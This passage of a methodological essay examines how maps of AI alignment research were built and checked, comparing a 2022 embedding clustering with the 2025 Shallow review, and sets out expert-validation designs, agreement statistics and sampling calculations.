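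The governance group's 383 texts make up 12% of the map because the bibliographies and the forum included governance as part of alignment research. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2024) instead lists aligning systems' goals with human goals, assuring their performance and governing the technology as separate problems, and the *Shallow review* leaves policy out altogether. An algorithm can only divide the texts it receives, so it can't settle whether governance belongs to the field.

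### Subject or platform?

According to Kirchner and colleagues, the texts in the agent and tool groups tend to come from arXiv and those in the other three groups from the forum. If "tend to" means more than half in each case, the agent and tool groups together must contain at least 581 arXiv papers, or 82% of the 707 in the corpus. The groups and the platforms would then overlap so much that it would be hard to tell which of the two the map shows.

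The team interpreted this as a difference between applied and theoretical research, with applied researchers publishing papers and theorists writing posts. That is plausible, but the embeddings may instead reflect the different styles of abstracts and posts. The team acknowledged that differences in formatting could bias the embedding.

Platform can't explain the whole map, though. It might separate papers from posts, but it doesn't explain why the posts fall into three groups with different leading authors and vocabularies. The team also saw a gradual transition between papers and posts in the UMAP plot, where a purely stylistic split might have left a gap. This is weaker evidence, because UMAP can create or close gaps. Most likely, the platforms influenced the main boundary, between applied and theoretical work, and the finer divisions depend more on subject matter.

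Researchers often announce a paper in a post on the forum, so someone could test this by collecting a few hundred such pairs and checking whether each post lands in the same group as its paper. If the two often landed in different groups, subject matter could hardly be the reason, because both describe the same research.

### What the stability check tested

Kirchner and colleagues' classifier found 4,621 more papers on arXiv. They added these to the corpus and redrew the UMAP plot, colouring the original texts by their old groups and leaving the new papers grey. The colours still occupied separate regions, so Kirchner and colleagues concluded that the additions had not disrupted the clusters.

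However, they report repeating only the projection. To learn whether the same five groups would appear in the larger corpus, they would have had to run k-means again, with the new papers making up 62% of the texts. A one-dimensional example shows why the two checks can give different results. K-means with two groups divides texts at positions 0, 1, 9 and 10 into {0, 1} and {9, 10}. If six new texts arrive at position 20, the best division puts all four old texts in one group and the six new ones in the other. But the old texts haven't moved, so in a plot that kept their original colours, {0, 1} and {9, 10} would still look like stable groups.

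The new papers were also an easy test of the map, because the classifier was more likely to accept papers similar to those already on it and to reject any that could have disrupted it. Even so, the team noticed that the additions seemed to fill some of the space between the foundations and agent alignment groups, which suggests that missing papers had made the two groups look further apart than they were.

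A stronger check would have been to cluster the enlarged corpus from scratch and calculate the adjusted Rand index between the old and new clusterings of the original texts. The paper doesn't report this index, either for that comparison or for the repeated k-means runs it describes as robust.

### How provisional names became subfields

Kirchner and colleagues describe their groups more confidently in the discussion and abstract than where they first name them. They initially call the names "putative", and a little later say they are "hopeful" that the groups match structures in the field. In the discussion, they write that the division "mirrors known structures in the field", and in the abstract, that several subfields have been "emerging in parallel".

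The claim about known structures is partly circular. People who knew the field gave the groups names already in use, then found that the groups corresponded to familiar subfields. They could probably have done the same with four groups or seven. Showing a match would require comparing the groups with an existing list of subfields text by text, which the paper doesn't do.

The abstract omits three qualifications: the number of groups was a subjective choice, the groups have alternative names, and texts in the same group need not share an agenda. A later author who reads only the abstract might therefore write that the team discovered five subfields of alignment research. Anyone who uses the map as evidence about the field should instead cite the five groups as one possible division of two sources in early 2022.

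### A map that people drew and models helped to sort

The *Shallow review* covers technical work from 30 November 2024 to 30 November 2025. It sorts about 800 links into roughly 70 research agendas and gives each agenda a short description, some names, known critiques and a list of outputs. Its makers call it shallow because they are not specialists in most of the subjects and spent only about two hours on each entry.

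The review's makers searched arXiv for "AI alignment", "AI safety" and "steerability", and collected all papers by about 120 safety researchers. They added every Alignment Forum post, LessWrong posts on AI, four other people's lists of links, conference pages and a year of Twitter. These sources fill some of each other's gaps, since the researcher list can catch papers that never use the word "alignment" and the forum can supply posts that nobody cites. The review's entry on AI control, a subject almost absent from the IAPS and conference surveys, lists 22 outputs from one year. The makers still expect to miss early-stage or hard-to-explain work, and say that they mostly capture problems on which someone can already write a paper.

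When the team had about 300 links and the number was growing fast, they built programs to do some of the work. Language models extracted details such as titles and authors, filtered the links for relevance and provisionally assigned them to agendas. According to *Methodology*, this pass had "systematic omissions", so the team reviewed and reclassified the links by hand. They don't say which kinds of work the models missed or how much. Those details would have been among the few direct observations of how language models screen alignment research.

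The manual pass was also limited to links that a model had already filtered, though the team had set the filter conservatively. People could correct a wrong agenda or remove an irrelevant paper, but they would not have seen a relevant paper that the filter had rejected unless it reached them another way. Many papers did, because the team added a lot of links by hand. The team published its 3,300 candidate links, so someone could measure the remaining loss by taking a few hundred that don't appear in the review and asking a specialist how many belong there.

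The review's makers mention more than 3,000 links in one place and a raw scrape of "2000+" in another, of which they included about 700, and they don't explain how the figures relate. The review has about 800 links, compared with 300 in the 2024 edition and 200 in 2023. If the field grows by 20% a year, as they estimate, 300 links would have become 360. Most of the other 440 would then come from a more thorough search, and the makers do say they looked harder. A graph of links per edition would therefore mainly show improvements in the search.

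### Why the team kept its own categories

The makers started from the previous year's taxonomy, drafted a new one and changed it as they worked, splitting some agendas and merging others. They say an agenda can rest on similar methods, similar aims or "something sociological about leaders and collaborators". They replaced the previous top-level division between "control" and "understanding" with one between "black-box" work, which deals with a model's behaviour, and "white-box" work, which looks inside it. Both divisions are reasonable. The change came partly from the makers and partly from the field, so someone comparing the two editions by category could mistake it for a shift in research alone.

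The automated clustering that disappointed the makers seems to have been an attempt to get a language model to revise the taxonomy from the bottom up to fit the papers. They describe clustering with specialised embeddings as an option they are still considering, so they had apparently not tried anything like the 2022 method. Their experience is therefore evidence against one way of using a language model on one taxonomy, but is little evidence about clustering embeddings. They also compared the model's proposal with a structure they had built themselves.

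Their tree can list a paper under more than one topic, a clear advantage over k-means, which must put each text in exactly one group. For example, one paper presents MONA, a training method meant to stop a model from cheating through multi-step plans. The tree lists it both under using AI to solve alignment and under "mild optimisation", the attempt to build systems that don't pursue a goal to extremes, so a reader interested in either topic will find it.

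Listing works under more than one agenda makes counts less reliable, however, because the outputs across all agendas add up to more than the number of works. Works also repeat within an agenda, as "Agentic Misalignment" and "Petri" each appear twice among the 57 outputs under "Various Redteams". The repeated entries may lead to different versions, such as a paper and a blog post, but a program that counted lines would still count each work twice. The staffing estimates are rough. The range is 10 to 50 full-time researchers for unlearning (removing knowledge from a model) and 10 to 100 for safer open-weight models, so a funder can't tell from these ranges which of the two has more people.

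### Expert review and four false entries

Ten friends of the team who work in AI safety read the draft, which was about 80 pages long. The team edited it, then asked 50 technical researchers for a quick review of the parts they knew. For most agendas with no public output, the team also asked the people involved whether anything was missing. The 2022 paper describes much less outside checking and thanks three people for feedback.

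The team doesn't report how many of the 50 replied or what changed as a result. The acknowledgements list 34 people, but for several kinds of help. Even if each of the 50 had checked a different agenda, about 20 of the roughly 70 agendas would have had no specialist reader.

The false entries that a commenter reported after publication were in a smaller agenda, AE Studio's "neglected approaches" work. One of the three invented titles was "Engineering Alignment: A Practical Framework for Prototyping 'Negative Tax' Solutions". Speaking for the group, the commenter supplied the real titles, which include "Momentum Point-Perplexity Mechanics in Large Language Models". The entry's critique, "The 'Alignment Bonus' is a Dangerous Mirage", was also invented, and its URL contained the words "example-critique". None of the five individuals listed under that agenda is among the 34 people named in the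 acknowledgements. Perhaps nobody who knew the group's papers had read the entry, although the acknowledgements also thank unnamed others.

The makers have since corrected the entry, though they don't appear to have replied under the comment. By February 2026, the review's web page on the agenda, *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach*, gave a real title. By July, the post listed the three real works and had nothing after the word "Critiques". The blank is accurate but ambiguous, since a reader can't tell whether nobody has criticised the approach or the team hasn't found the criticism. The makers warn that their coverage of critiques is probably "severely lacking".

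It is not known how the false titles arose. The commenter suspected that a language model had made them up and that they had gone unnoticed in review. The evidence is consistent with this. One title echoes the agenda's own description, which mentions prototyping and "negative alignment taxes", and the placeholder address looks like something a program filled in. The makers told another commenter that they had written the review entirely themselves, and referred to their published account of how they used models. According to that account, they used models to extract details of papers and to do the final formatting. Either step could affect a title, but the account doesn't mention this error.

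The commenter didn't know how many other sections had the same problem. Three false titles among 800 links would be a rate of 0.4%, but only if readers had found them all. All three outputs under the agenda were wrong, so the error probably affected the whole entry at once. Checking one link from each of the 70 agendas would catch every agenda whose titles are all false. Checking a random sample of 70 of the 800 links would take the same effort but have only a 24% chance of including at least one of the three.

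### Who decided what

| Step | 2022 map | 2025 review |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing sources | People | People |
| Selecting works | People, for papers; nearly all posts included | Language models, then people |
| Drawing boundaries | K-means, with a number chosen by people | People |
| Placing works | K-means | Language models, then people |
| Naming groups | People | People |
| Outside review | Feedback from three people | 10 readers, 50 more asked |

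The table shows weaknesses in the work of both people and machines, so it doesn't support a simple ranking of people over machines. In 2022, many of the weakest points were human decisions, such as the choice of five groups and of names that went beyond what the word clouds could confirm. In 2025, the makers judged the models' screening inadequate, but people who were closely watching the output then missed the false titles. A program that compared each title with the linked page would have been a better way to find the three that don't exist than reading 800 plausible titles.

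Readers will correct a map more often if it is easier to check, even if it has fewer errors. The *Shallow review* makes hundreds of small claims that anyone can check by opening a link, and many of the people it describes read its open comment section. The 2022 paper makes a few broad claims, and no single text could prove that "value alignment" is the wrong name for 670 others. The false entries that readers found in the review therefore don't show that the 2022 paper was more accurate.

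The 2022 team also built prototypes that would have produced more checkable claims. One summarised articles using a language model with 6 billion parameters, trained further on the dataset. Another found texts similar to a forum post and used an OpenAI model to explain what they had in common. The paper includes screenshots of these tools but reports no test of their output.

The two projects differ in too many ways for their results to show whether an algorithm or a person divides alignment research better. They cover different years and subjects, and only one includes governance. Their groups also range in size from a handful of texts to hundreds. A fair comparison would apply both methods to the same texts. The *Shallow review*'s data is public, so anyone could embed its works, cluster them as the 2022 project did, and count how often two works from the same agenda end up in the same group.

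## Testing a map against expert judgement

The *Shallow review*'s agendas would be a convenient standard for judging an algorithm's groups, but they reflect how one team saw the field in 2025. If the groups didn't match the agendas, the comparison alone couldn't show which was wrong. Specialists from outside both projects could help, as long as they judged the papers before seeing either map.

Bibliometricians seldom test their maps against expert judgement. Held and Velden noted in *How to interpret algorithmically constructed topical structures of research specialties?* (2019) that algorithms for finding topics had multiplied while studies validating the results remained relatively scarce. They compared two maps of invasion biology, the study of species that spread into new regions, and left consulting biologists for a later stage. No blind test of a machine-made map of AI safety seems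 to exist, so most of the evidence comes from chemistry, physics and language research.

### Why approval of a finished map is weak evidence

The easiest test is to show experts the map and ask whether it looks right, but this is weak evidence because people who know a field well can explain why almost any of its papers belong together. Suppose a cluster called "Trustworthy evaluation" contains papers on dangerous capabilities, errors in benchmarks and whether models answer honestly. An expert could easily connect these subjects, and could probably have connected three others too. *The interpretation of topic models for scholarly analysis* criticises a similar habit, in which researchers name topics by "eyeballing" their top words.

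Experts notice a wrong entry more easily than a missing one, because nothing on the map reminds them of the missing paper. Suppose a map has 50 wrong entries and 50 omissions, and an expert spots 80% of the wrong entries but only 20% of the omissions. The expert will report 40 wrong entries and 10 omissions, and the mapmaker may conclude that omissions are the smaller problem.

An expert's judgement of a map can depend on the expert as much as on the map. Tijssen (1993), in *A scientometric cognitive study of neural network research*, drew a "mental map" of how each of 14 researchers saw the structure of their field. The researchers' judgements of bibliometric maps varied with how they saw the field and how useful they thought such maps were. Tijssen also combined their views into a common map, which differed significantly from one computed from words that occur together. The two maps resembled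 each other only in their main features.

Criticism from experts is more informative than approval. Two specialists who examined clusters for Šubelj and colleagues found that one on visualising bibliometric networks also held many papers on other subjects, such as citation indicators. A mapmaker can act on a complaint like that. To make approval more informative, the mapmaker could create a decoy map by moving a fifth of the papers into neighbouring clusters and writing new labels by the same procedure, then ask experts which map they prefer. If eight experts all preferred the real map, luck would be an unlikely explanation, since eight guesses would all be right only once in 256 times.

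### Designs that give stronger evidence

In a blind placement test, experts receive titles and abstracts without the cluster names and sort them into piles. The mapmaker compares the piles with the clusters, for instance with the adjusted Rand index. Experts can't sort 4,000 papers this way, but they can judge pairs. The mapmaker mixes pairs from inside a cluster with pairs from either side of a boundary and asks experts whether the two papers in each pair share a topic. If experts answer yes for 75% of the pairs inside clusters and 70% of the pairs across a boundary, they hardly recognise that boundary. If they answer yes for only 15% of the pairs across it, the boundary has good support.

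Authors can place their own papers on the map, and they know those papers better than anyone else. But they may describe a paper by its aim rather than its contents. Someone who works on robustness to help prevent a catastrophe might file a paper under AI safety when a reader of the abstract would not. A mapmaker should therefore record the author's placement as one informed view.

To test a map for omissions, experts should list the works they consider essential before they open it. Suppose ten experts name 150 different works in total, and the corpus contains 120 of them. Recall for essential works is then 80%, but recall for the whole field is probably lower, because famous papers are the easiest to find. The test would be harder if the experts also named a few recent or little-known works. Their lists can also serve as the second list in a coverage estimate, although lists made from memory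 tend to share the same famous papers.

A good label should let readers judge which other papers belong in the cluster. To test this, the mapmaker sets aside some papers from every cluster before anyone writes the labels. Experts then assign each of these papers to a cluster or to "none of these", using only the cluster labels and descriptions as a guide.

*ProxAnn* (2025) uses a related design for evaluating topics and clusters. Annotators infer a cluster's category from its keywords and a sample of its documents. They then judge how well other documents fit that category and rank documents by how representative they are. This is more demanding than an intrusion test because annotators have to apply the category to new texts. However, it tests a published label only if the mapmaker shows annotators that label instead of the sample. *ProxAnn* also adapts the instructions so that a language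 model can replace the annotators. A mapmaker should avoid using the model that wrote the labels, because it might match papers to a label through the same associations that led it to choose that label.

Even a map that passes these tests may not help anyone. Hingmire, Li and colleagues (2025), who ran user studies to see how people interpret topics, point out that coherence scores and word intrusion don't measure how much a topic helps people explore a corpus. For AI safety, a mapmaker could ask newcomers which methods researchers have tried for detecting deception in language models. Half would use the map and half an ordinary search engine, and a specialist would grade the answers without knowing which tool each person had used.

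### Measuring agreement between two experts

Most of these designs produce verdicts from several experts, and the experts won't always agree. Suppose two of them judge 100 placements on a map:

| | Second expert accepts | Second expert rejects |
|---|---:|---:|
| First expert accepts | 70 | 10 |
| First expert rejects | 10 | 10 |

They agree on 80 placements, so their raw agreement is 80%. Each of them accepts 80 of the 100, so by chance both would accept 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the placements and both would reject 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, for a total of 68%. Cohen's kappa is therefore

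κ = (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.12/0.32 = 0.375.

The two experts agree fairly well about which placements are good but poorly about which are bad. When one accepts a placement, the other also accepts it 88% of the time (70 of 80). Each expert rejects 20 placements, but only half of those are also rejected by the other.

Kappa also depends on how common each verdict is. If the experts had both accepted 40 placements and both rejected another 40, with the same 20 disagreements, raw agreement would still be 80%, but kappa would be 0.6. Kappa can therefore be low because a map is good and has few errors for the experts to agree on. Publishing all four counts lets readers check for this.

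### Two chemists and one cluster

In *Algorithmically generated subject categories based on citation relations*, Haunschild, Schier and colleagues (2017) tested one cluster from a map of many millions of papers. Waltman and van Eck had made the map from direct citations, and the Leiden Ranking of universities uses a different version of it. The cluster contained 1,739 papers, and one of its five labels was "overall water splitting", a subject that matters for producing hydrogen from water.

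Two chemists independently judged whether each paper in a random sample of 123 was about overall water splitting. One accepted 62 papers and the other accepted 70. They agreed on 105 papers (85%), with a kappa of 0.71. Both accepted only 57 papers (46%), so the label was wrong or doubtful for more than half the sample. The sampling error on the 46% is about nine points either way.

The team then used a keyword search to identify the map's papers on water splitting. Of the 1,692 it found, only 695 (41%) were in the cluster with that label. The other 997 were spread over 247 clusters, none of which held more than 90 of them. By this measure, someone who looked only in the labelled cluster would have missed most of the topic.

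The search itself seems to have worked well. It had found 53 of the 57 papers that both chemists accepted and none of the 48 that both rejected. But all these papers came from the labelled cluster, so they are little help in estimating how many of the 997 papers elsewhere belonged to the topic.

A badly chosen label may also partly explain the low share of matching papers. The cluster's other labels included a chemical compound and "sacrificial agent", so the cluster itself could be coherent. The chemists, two of the study's authors, judged the papers against only one label. If they had also sorted the rejected papers by subject, they could have told whether the problem was the label or the grouping. Haunschild and colleagues concluded that their results cast doubt on how well the map separates topics, and recommended larger studies.

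### Fourteen physicists and their own papers

*Challenges to the validity of topic reconstruction* (Held, Laudel and Gläser, 2021) started from researchers' views of their own work, using interviews with 14 physicists who study atoms, molecules and light. Twelve of them had moved into experiments on Bose–Einstein condensation, a state that gases of atoms can reach when cooled almost to absolute zero.

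Before each interview, the project grouped the physicist's papers by bibliographic coupling and drew the result. The physicist then confirmed the groups or corrected them by merging some and splitting others. The interviews averaged 90 minutes. The study used 46 sets of papers that the physicists had identified as topics.

The team clustered 96,137 papers from the wider field, including 78% of the physicists' own papers. They linked papers by direct citation and by bibliographic coupling, and applied two algorithms to each, Leiden (a successor to Louvain) and Infomap. They also varied how finely the algorithms divided the field, which produced 247 clusterings. A clustering counted as recovering a topic if one cluster contained all the topic's papers and none from the same physicist's other topics.

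The clusterings very rarely recovered a physicist's topic. None recovered all the topics of any one physicist, and many topics did not appear at any level of detail. Some topics split and rejoined as the settings changed, and some were split in a coarse clustering but whole in a finer one. No combination of links and algorithm was clearly better than the others, even though the physicists had corrected drafts made with bibliographic coupling, which should have favoured that method.

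The team also used keywords from the physicists' papers to build four broader topics. No clustering recovered three of them, including Bose–Einstein condensation, and the smallest was recovered only rarely. The team also could not see the new experimental field emerge in 1995, when physicists first produced a condensate. Some clusters started to grow quickly around then, but they mixed the experiments with earlier theory. A funder using a map of AI safety could likewise mistake a growing cluster of old and new work for a new topic.

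The all-or-nothing criterion may make these results look worse than they are. If each paper had an independent 95% chance of landing in its topic's main cluster, a topic with ten papers would have a 60% chance of keeping them all together, and a topic with 30 papers would have a 21% chance. In one fine-grained clustering, two clusters together contained almost all the papers on Bose–Einstein condensation, and the larger held few papers from the other three topics. A reader might find that good enough, but it counted as a failure. Measuring the share of pairs of papers on the same topic that were kept together would have distinguished near misses from worse failures.

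Held and colleagues considered whether the physicists' topics could be the problem. One physicist saw a single topic where another saw two, and some counted methods as separate topics. The team still found it extremely unlikely that none of the 46 sets matched a real topic. They concluded that no single method can be valid for every topic, and that citation records may not contain enough information to recover topics at all. Their test did not use the papers' wording, so text embeddings might do better or worse.

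The design would suit AI safety. A mapmaker could ask 20 researchers to sort their own papers and forum posts by topic, preferably without showing them a draft that could influence them, and then check whether the papers and posts each researcher grouped together are also together on the map.

### Hand labels and automatic clusters in alignment research

The closest thing to such a comparison in alignment research is *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026), a survey of language research on whether AI systems behave in socially desirable ways. The survey started with 37,260 entries published since 2022 in the ACL Anthology, a large archive of papers on language processing. It kept the 1,089 papers that had at least two matches with keywords such as "moral", "value" and "feedback".

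Automatic clustering then sorted these into 20 groups and a large remainder. Dönmez and Falenska removed ten groups that seemed to be about other subjects, such as medicine and code generation, which left 790 papers. (They report removing 373 papers, but the group sizes add up to 298, which fits the 790.) Three annotators read the titles and abstracts of the 790 and judged 497 to be about alignment. Of these, 291 had a social focus, and dropping ten that went beyond text left 281.

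Of the 790 papers that the automatic steps kept, 497 were alignment research in general, a precision of about 63%. The recall is unknown because the annotators did not read the 298 papers in the removed groups. Reading them would have added 38% to the annotators' work and revealed any relevant ones. The removed groups came from embeddings reduced with UMAP at a setting of two neighbours, whereas Kirchner and colleagues had found their own picture unstable below 40 neighbours.

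The annotators were master's students in computational linguistics, so they knew the field but were not senior specialists. They first labelled 100 papers in two rounds of 50. After each round, they discussed their disagreements and received feedback. In the first round, the average kappa between pairs of annotators was 0.55 for whether a paper was about alignment and 0.57 for whether it had a social focus. In the second, the averages rose to 0.80 and 0.73, but pairs still varied widely, with kappas from 0.59 to 0.92 for social focus. With only 50 papers in a round, a single pair's kappa could easily be off by 0.2.

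The improvement suggests the students had learned to apply the same definitions, but it does not show that other researchers would accept them. The annotators worked individually after the second round, so whether a borderline paper entered the corpus probably depended partly on who read it.

They also recorded each paper's alignment target, meaning the behaviour it aimed to produce or assess. Dönmez and Falenska merged some of the 25 resulting labels, then used word frequencies to sort the same 281 abstracts into ten automatic clusters. The table pairs some of the hand-assigned targets with the clusters whose names are closest:

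| Subject | Papers with this target | Papers in the closest cluster |
|---|---:|---:|
| Safety | 62 | 32 |
| Culture | 33 | 16 |
| Personalisation | 31 | 25 |
| Morality and ethics | 26 | 22 |
| Factual accuracy | 22 | 17 |
| Bias and fairness | 19 | 45 |
| Values | 15 | 28 |
| No clear target | 69 | no such cluster |
| Learning from human preferences | no such target | 75 (two clusters) |

The two methods give very different impressions of the same corpus, even considering that a paper could have several targets but only one cluster. The share of papers about safety is 22% by hand-assigned target and 11% by cluster.

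One likely reason is that the clusters mix aims with methods. A paper that uses human feedback to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests aims at safety, but its abstract may mostly use training vocabulary. It could then end up in one of the two clusters on human preferences, which together hold more than a quarter of the corpus.

Dönmez and Falenska report that most clusters broadly matched the corresponding targets. They regard the two approaches as complementary and attribute many of the mismatches to vague or inconsistent terms in the papers. That explanation is plausible, but they give no kappa for the targets, so some mismatches could also be annotators' mistakes. They also give no overall measure of agreement between targets and clusters. Similar totals don't show agreement, since the 26 papers with a moral target and the 22 in the moral cluster need not be the same papers.

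The most common target label was "underspecified", used for 69 papers (25%). Annotators were told to use it when an abstract did not state a clear target. The automatic method had no such option and assigned every paper to a cluster, which made the literature look more orderly than the annotators found it.

### How disagreement limits a map's score

If experts disagree with one another, no map can agree perfectly with all of them. Suppose every placement is either right or wrong, and experts judge it correctly with probability *a*, making mistakes independently. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement is

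a² + (1 − a)².

If they agree on 80% of placements, *a* is about 0.89. A program that got every placement right would then match a single expert only about 89% of the time. If someone kept adjusting the program until it matched that expert 95% of the time, it would be reproducing some of the expert's mistakes.

This calculation assumes that there is a right answer, but experts may disagree because they define AI safety differently. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 papers, 200 of them on robustness, and half the experts count robustness as safety work. A map that includes all the robustness papers will agree with half the experts on every paper and with the other half on 80% of them, an average of 90%. A map that includes only some of them, or none, will have the same average. No correction could raise this score, so reporting it as "90% accuracy" would wrongly suggest that the map has 100 mistakes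 to fix.

Some disagreements over these maps are about what counts as safety work. The argument over verification papers in Riedel and Deibel's database was one of these, and neither side had misread an abstract. *Whose Safety?* left robustness and explainability out of its safety category, while the classification it was compared with included them. Dönmez and Falenska's annotators reported that papers used the words "safety", "values" and "fairness" in substantially different ways.

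To distinguish experts' mistakes from real differences of opinion, a mapmaker can ask them to judge some of the same papers again a few weeks later. If experts contradict their own earlier verdicts on 5% of papers but contradict each other on 20%, most of the disagreement reflects different views. Discussing each case until everyone agrees would raise kappa but hide those differences. Publishing the map's score for each group of experts, with the definition that group used, would be more useful.

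Tijssen found that researchers in the same subject were more likely to share views. A panel recruited from one laboratory might therefore agree enough to have a high kappa and still represent only a small part of the field. A panel for AI safety should include, for example, people who work on interpretability, robustness, governance and theory, and some who publish mainly on forums.

### Comparing taxonomies made by experts

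Published divisions of the field show how much the choice of standard can matter:

| Scheme | How it divides the work | Governance |
|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues, as Dönmez and Falenska describe it | Robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality | Included, alongside training |
| Leech and colleagues | Problems to solve, such as aligning goals and assuring performance | A separate problem |
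| *Shallow review* | Research agendas, with a broad split between studying a model's behaviour and looking inside it | Left out |

A paper that reads a model's internal activity to detect attempts to deceive its overseers would probably go under interpretability or controllability in the first scheme and under assuring performance in the second. In the *Shallow review*, it would count as work that looks inside the model. A map that grouped it with other interpretability papers would score well against the first scheme or the *Shallow review*, while one that grouped it with behavioural tests for deception might do better against the second scheme.

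Despite these differences, some groupings are better than others. Held and colleagues argue that a field can have several valid divisions, but that whoever tests a map must choose and justify the standard in advance. Otherwise a mapmaker could compare the clusters with many taxonomies and report only the best match. If a map of AI safety did badly against every scheme its makers had named beforehand, they would need a good explanation.

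### How many entries to check

Experts' time is limited, so a mapmaker needs to know how large a sample to give them. The usual formula for estimating a percentage is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/e²

where *p* is the expected accuracy, *e* is the margin of error, and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. If the mapmaker expects about 90% of placements to be right and wants an estimate within five points, n is 3.84 × 0.9 × 0.1/0.05², or about 139 randomly chosen entries. Halving the margin to 2.5 points takes four times as many, about 554.

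As with the conference project's rejected papers, finding no errors in 300 randomly chosen entries doesn't rule out an error rate of about 1%, which would mean about 40 wrong entries on a map of 4,000.

A simple random sample can also miss small topics. On the same map, a sample of 139 papers would miss a topic with 40 papers about 24% of the time. Even if the topic did appear, one or two papers would be too few to judge it by.

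The remedy is to sample every combination of cluster and source separately. With ten clusters and two sources (papers and forum posts), checking 15 entries from each combination means reading 300 entries. If a third of the entries in one combination were wrong, the chance of finding no errors in 15 would be 0.2%. If a tenth were wrong, the chance would be 21%, so a sample this small can reveal a badly mapped area, but finding no errors doesn't establish that an area is mapped well.

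To estimate the accuracy of the whole map from such a sample, the mapmaker has to weight the accuracy of each part by its size. Suppose the map has 3,600 papers and 400 forum posts, and experts check 100 of each. They find that 95 papers and 70 posts are in the right place. The simple average is 82.5%, but papers make up 90% of the map, so the correct estimate is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 70% = 92.5%. The mapmaker should also publish the 70% figure for posts, because a reader looking for posts will find about 30% of them in the wrong place.
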